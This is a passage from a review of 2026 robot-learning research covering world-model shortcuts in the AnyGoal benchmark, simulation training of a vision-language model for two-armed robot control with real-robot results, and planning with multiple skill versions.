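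Carta and colleagues conclude that the other methods fail to reuse skills in this way. Their figures don't support this for BOSS, which fell only from 37% to 33%. HERAKLES's results on the sword also varied widely between runs.

### Familiar movements in new situations

To plan a movement, an agent has to predict what the movement will do. The theorem about world models implies that an agent competent at goals that take many steps must be able to make such predictions. But a network trained to predict the results of actions may not learn them for every situation, because its training data may come from an expert pursuing a single goal. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such networks can predict and plan for other goals.

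In one training task, an expert pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The expert nearly always moves towards the block when far from it. In the corresponding test, the agent must avoid the block. All the positions and movements appear in training, but some combinations, such as moving away from the block when far from it, are rare.

These data let a network learn a shortcut, which is to ignore the chosen action. Suppose the expert always moves right when it is to the left of the block. A network that always predicts a move to the right in that situation will make no errors there in training. If a planner then evaluates a move to the left, the network will still predict a move to the right. Nam and colleagues looked for this problem by changing the action while keeping the situation fixed. The predictions changed less in situations where the expert's behaviour followed a strong pattern. The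 shortcut would produce this result, but a small change in a prediction doesn't necessarily mean the prediction is wrong.

The benchmark has eight test tasks based on four training environments. Four of the tasks involve free movement, and four require contact with objects. Each factor, such as the agent's position or its action, had to stay within its training range, and at least 95% of its values had to be reasonably common in training. The researchers then measured how rare the full combinations of factors were. They tested five networks that worked from images and three that received the true positions of the agent and objects, so poor vision couldn't explain any failures by those three.

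When the networks received the true positions, planning was at least as successful on the free-movement tasks as on the original tasks. It was consistently less successful on the contact tasks, where prediction errors were often 10 to 1,000 times larger than before.

In empty space, a small move to the left has the same effect everywhere, so a network can add the movement to the position. The effect of pushing a block depends on where and at what angle the agent touches it, so adding separate contributions from position and action isn't enough. The kernel models had the same limitation. Small prediction errors also matter less in free movement, because an agent can usually reach its goal by many routes.

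The networks that worked from images often did worse, sometimes even with free movement. In one environment, an agent moves between two rooms and nothing else changes, so every test image resembles one from training. The networks predicted the new movements more accurately than the old ones, but planned less successfully. Their internal representations may have distorted the distances the planner needed.

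Nam and colleagues also describe a case in which a network wouldn't need to be trained on every combination. If the movement of a block depends only on how the agent touches it, training has to cover the different kinds of contact, but not each one at every place on the table. The network must still learn the effect of contact correctly, and how to ensure that from one expert's behaviour is an open problem. In the tests, the goal is a target situation instead of an instruction, so failures can't come from misunderstanding language.

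### A robot model trained in simulation

A robot can misunderstand instructions given in words. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) measured such misunderstandings separately from errors of motion. Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model that accepts images and text, controls their two-armed robot through a harness. The model names the objects to locate, and the harness returns their positions. The model then chooses a position and angle for each gripper, and conventional software calculates how to move the joints.

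Before any robot training, the model attempted RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks. Its plan had the right objects, destination and order in 95% of scenes. In 70%, it also queried the harness for the right objects and the harness found them all. When both the plan and the located objects were right, the model still completed only 9% of the tasks. Of its movement commands, 36% were correct, 32% were physically impossible, 15% had the right purpose but the wrong position or angle, and 16% were pointless, such as making a carrying motion with an empty gripper.

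The model therefore mainly needed to learn how to move. The researchers trained it on 40 simple simulated tasks, none of them in RoboLab-120, in which it picked up, placed, stacked or turned objects. It first imitated its own occasional successes. For tasks that it never completed, a search program returned to promising partial attempts and tried different continuations. The model then trained with rewards that gave some credit for approaching, grasping and lifting an object, and much more for finishing the task. The partial credit mattered because the model began this stage with no successes on some tasks.

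Training raised the share of correct movement commands from 36% to 85%, and success on RoboLab-120 from 8.3% to 74.0%. The trained and untrained models still gave the same objects, destination and order in more than 90% of scenes. When the harness had located the same objects for both, the untrained model succeeded 9.0% of the time and the trained one 73.6%, so most of the improvement came from better movement commands.

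Pikus and colleagues then recreated ten of the benchmark's tasks with a real robot, although the model had never trained on one. Each system attempted each task three times.

| System | Success in 30 trials | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 96.7% | 83–99% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same harness | 96.7% | 83–99% |
| GPT-6 Astra, another harness | 36.7% | 22–54% |
| MolmoAct2 | 33.3% | 19–51% |
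| Untrained model | 16.7% | 7–34% |

The difference between the trained and untrained models is too large to be due to chance. But the intervals are calculated as if all 30 trials were independent, when there were only ten tasks, so they are a less reliable guide to how the systems would perform on other tasks. The two results for GPT-6 Astra show that the harness can matter as much for a robot as for a software agent.

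MolmoAct2, which learned from data on robot actions, had nearly the opposite weakness to the untrained model. It could make the movements but often didn't follow the instruction. It put a Rubik's cube *in* a bowl in all three trials, but never managed to put it *behind* the bowl and often put it inside instead.

The researchers also demonstrated more unusual combinations. The trained model passed a test tube from one arm to the other in mid-air and put it in a rack, although it had never practised anything like a handover. It also found a checkmate in one move on a real chessboard and moved the piece, which required knowledge of chess from its original training and movement skills from the simulation. These were individual demonstrations without success rates, so they don't show how reliably the model can do these tasks.

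The same model could also control a simulated robot with one arm, a different gripper and different cameras. It succeeded on 55.9% of the RoboLab-120 tasks with this robot, and on 74.0% with the type of robot it had trained on.

### Skills that start where others finish

When a robot has a separate policy for each skill, the planner may put the skills in a sensible order but call one in a situation where it doesn't work. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned to take a red block out of a drawer and then put a blue one in. If the new goal is to leave the red block inside, the robot has to skip the removal and place the blue block in a drawer that still holds the red one, which may be a new situation for the placing skill.

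The system learns several versions of each skill from demonstrations, with a different assumption built into each version. One version of a grasp might depend only on the gripper's position relative to the object, so it still works when the object moves. The planner receives a description of each version, including its assumption and the situations the demonstrations covered.

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on five long simulated tasks, with 12 demonstrations of each. When they moved the objects, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 10% for a single policy trained on the whole task. It succeeded 92.5% of the time when a task started partway through or ended early, but these tests kept the skills in their original order. It solved only 8 of 16 tasks that required a new combination of skills. Success fell significantly when they removed the planner's descriptions of where each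 skill works but left the skills unchanged, so combining skills depends partly on this information.
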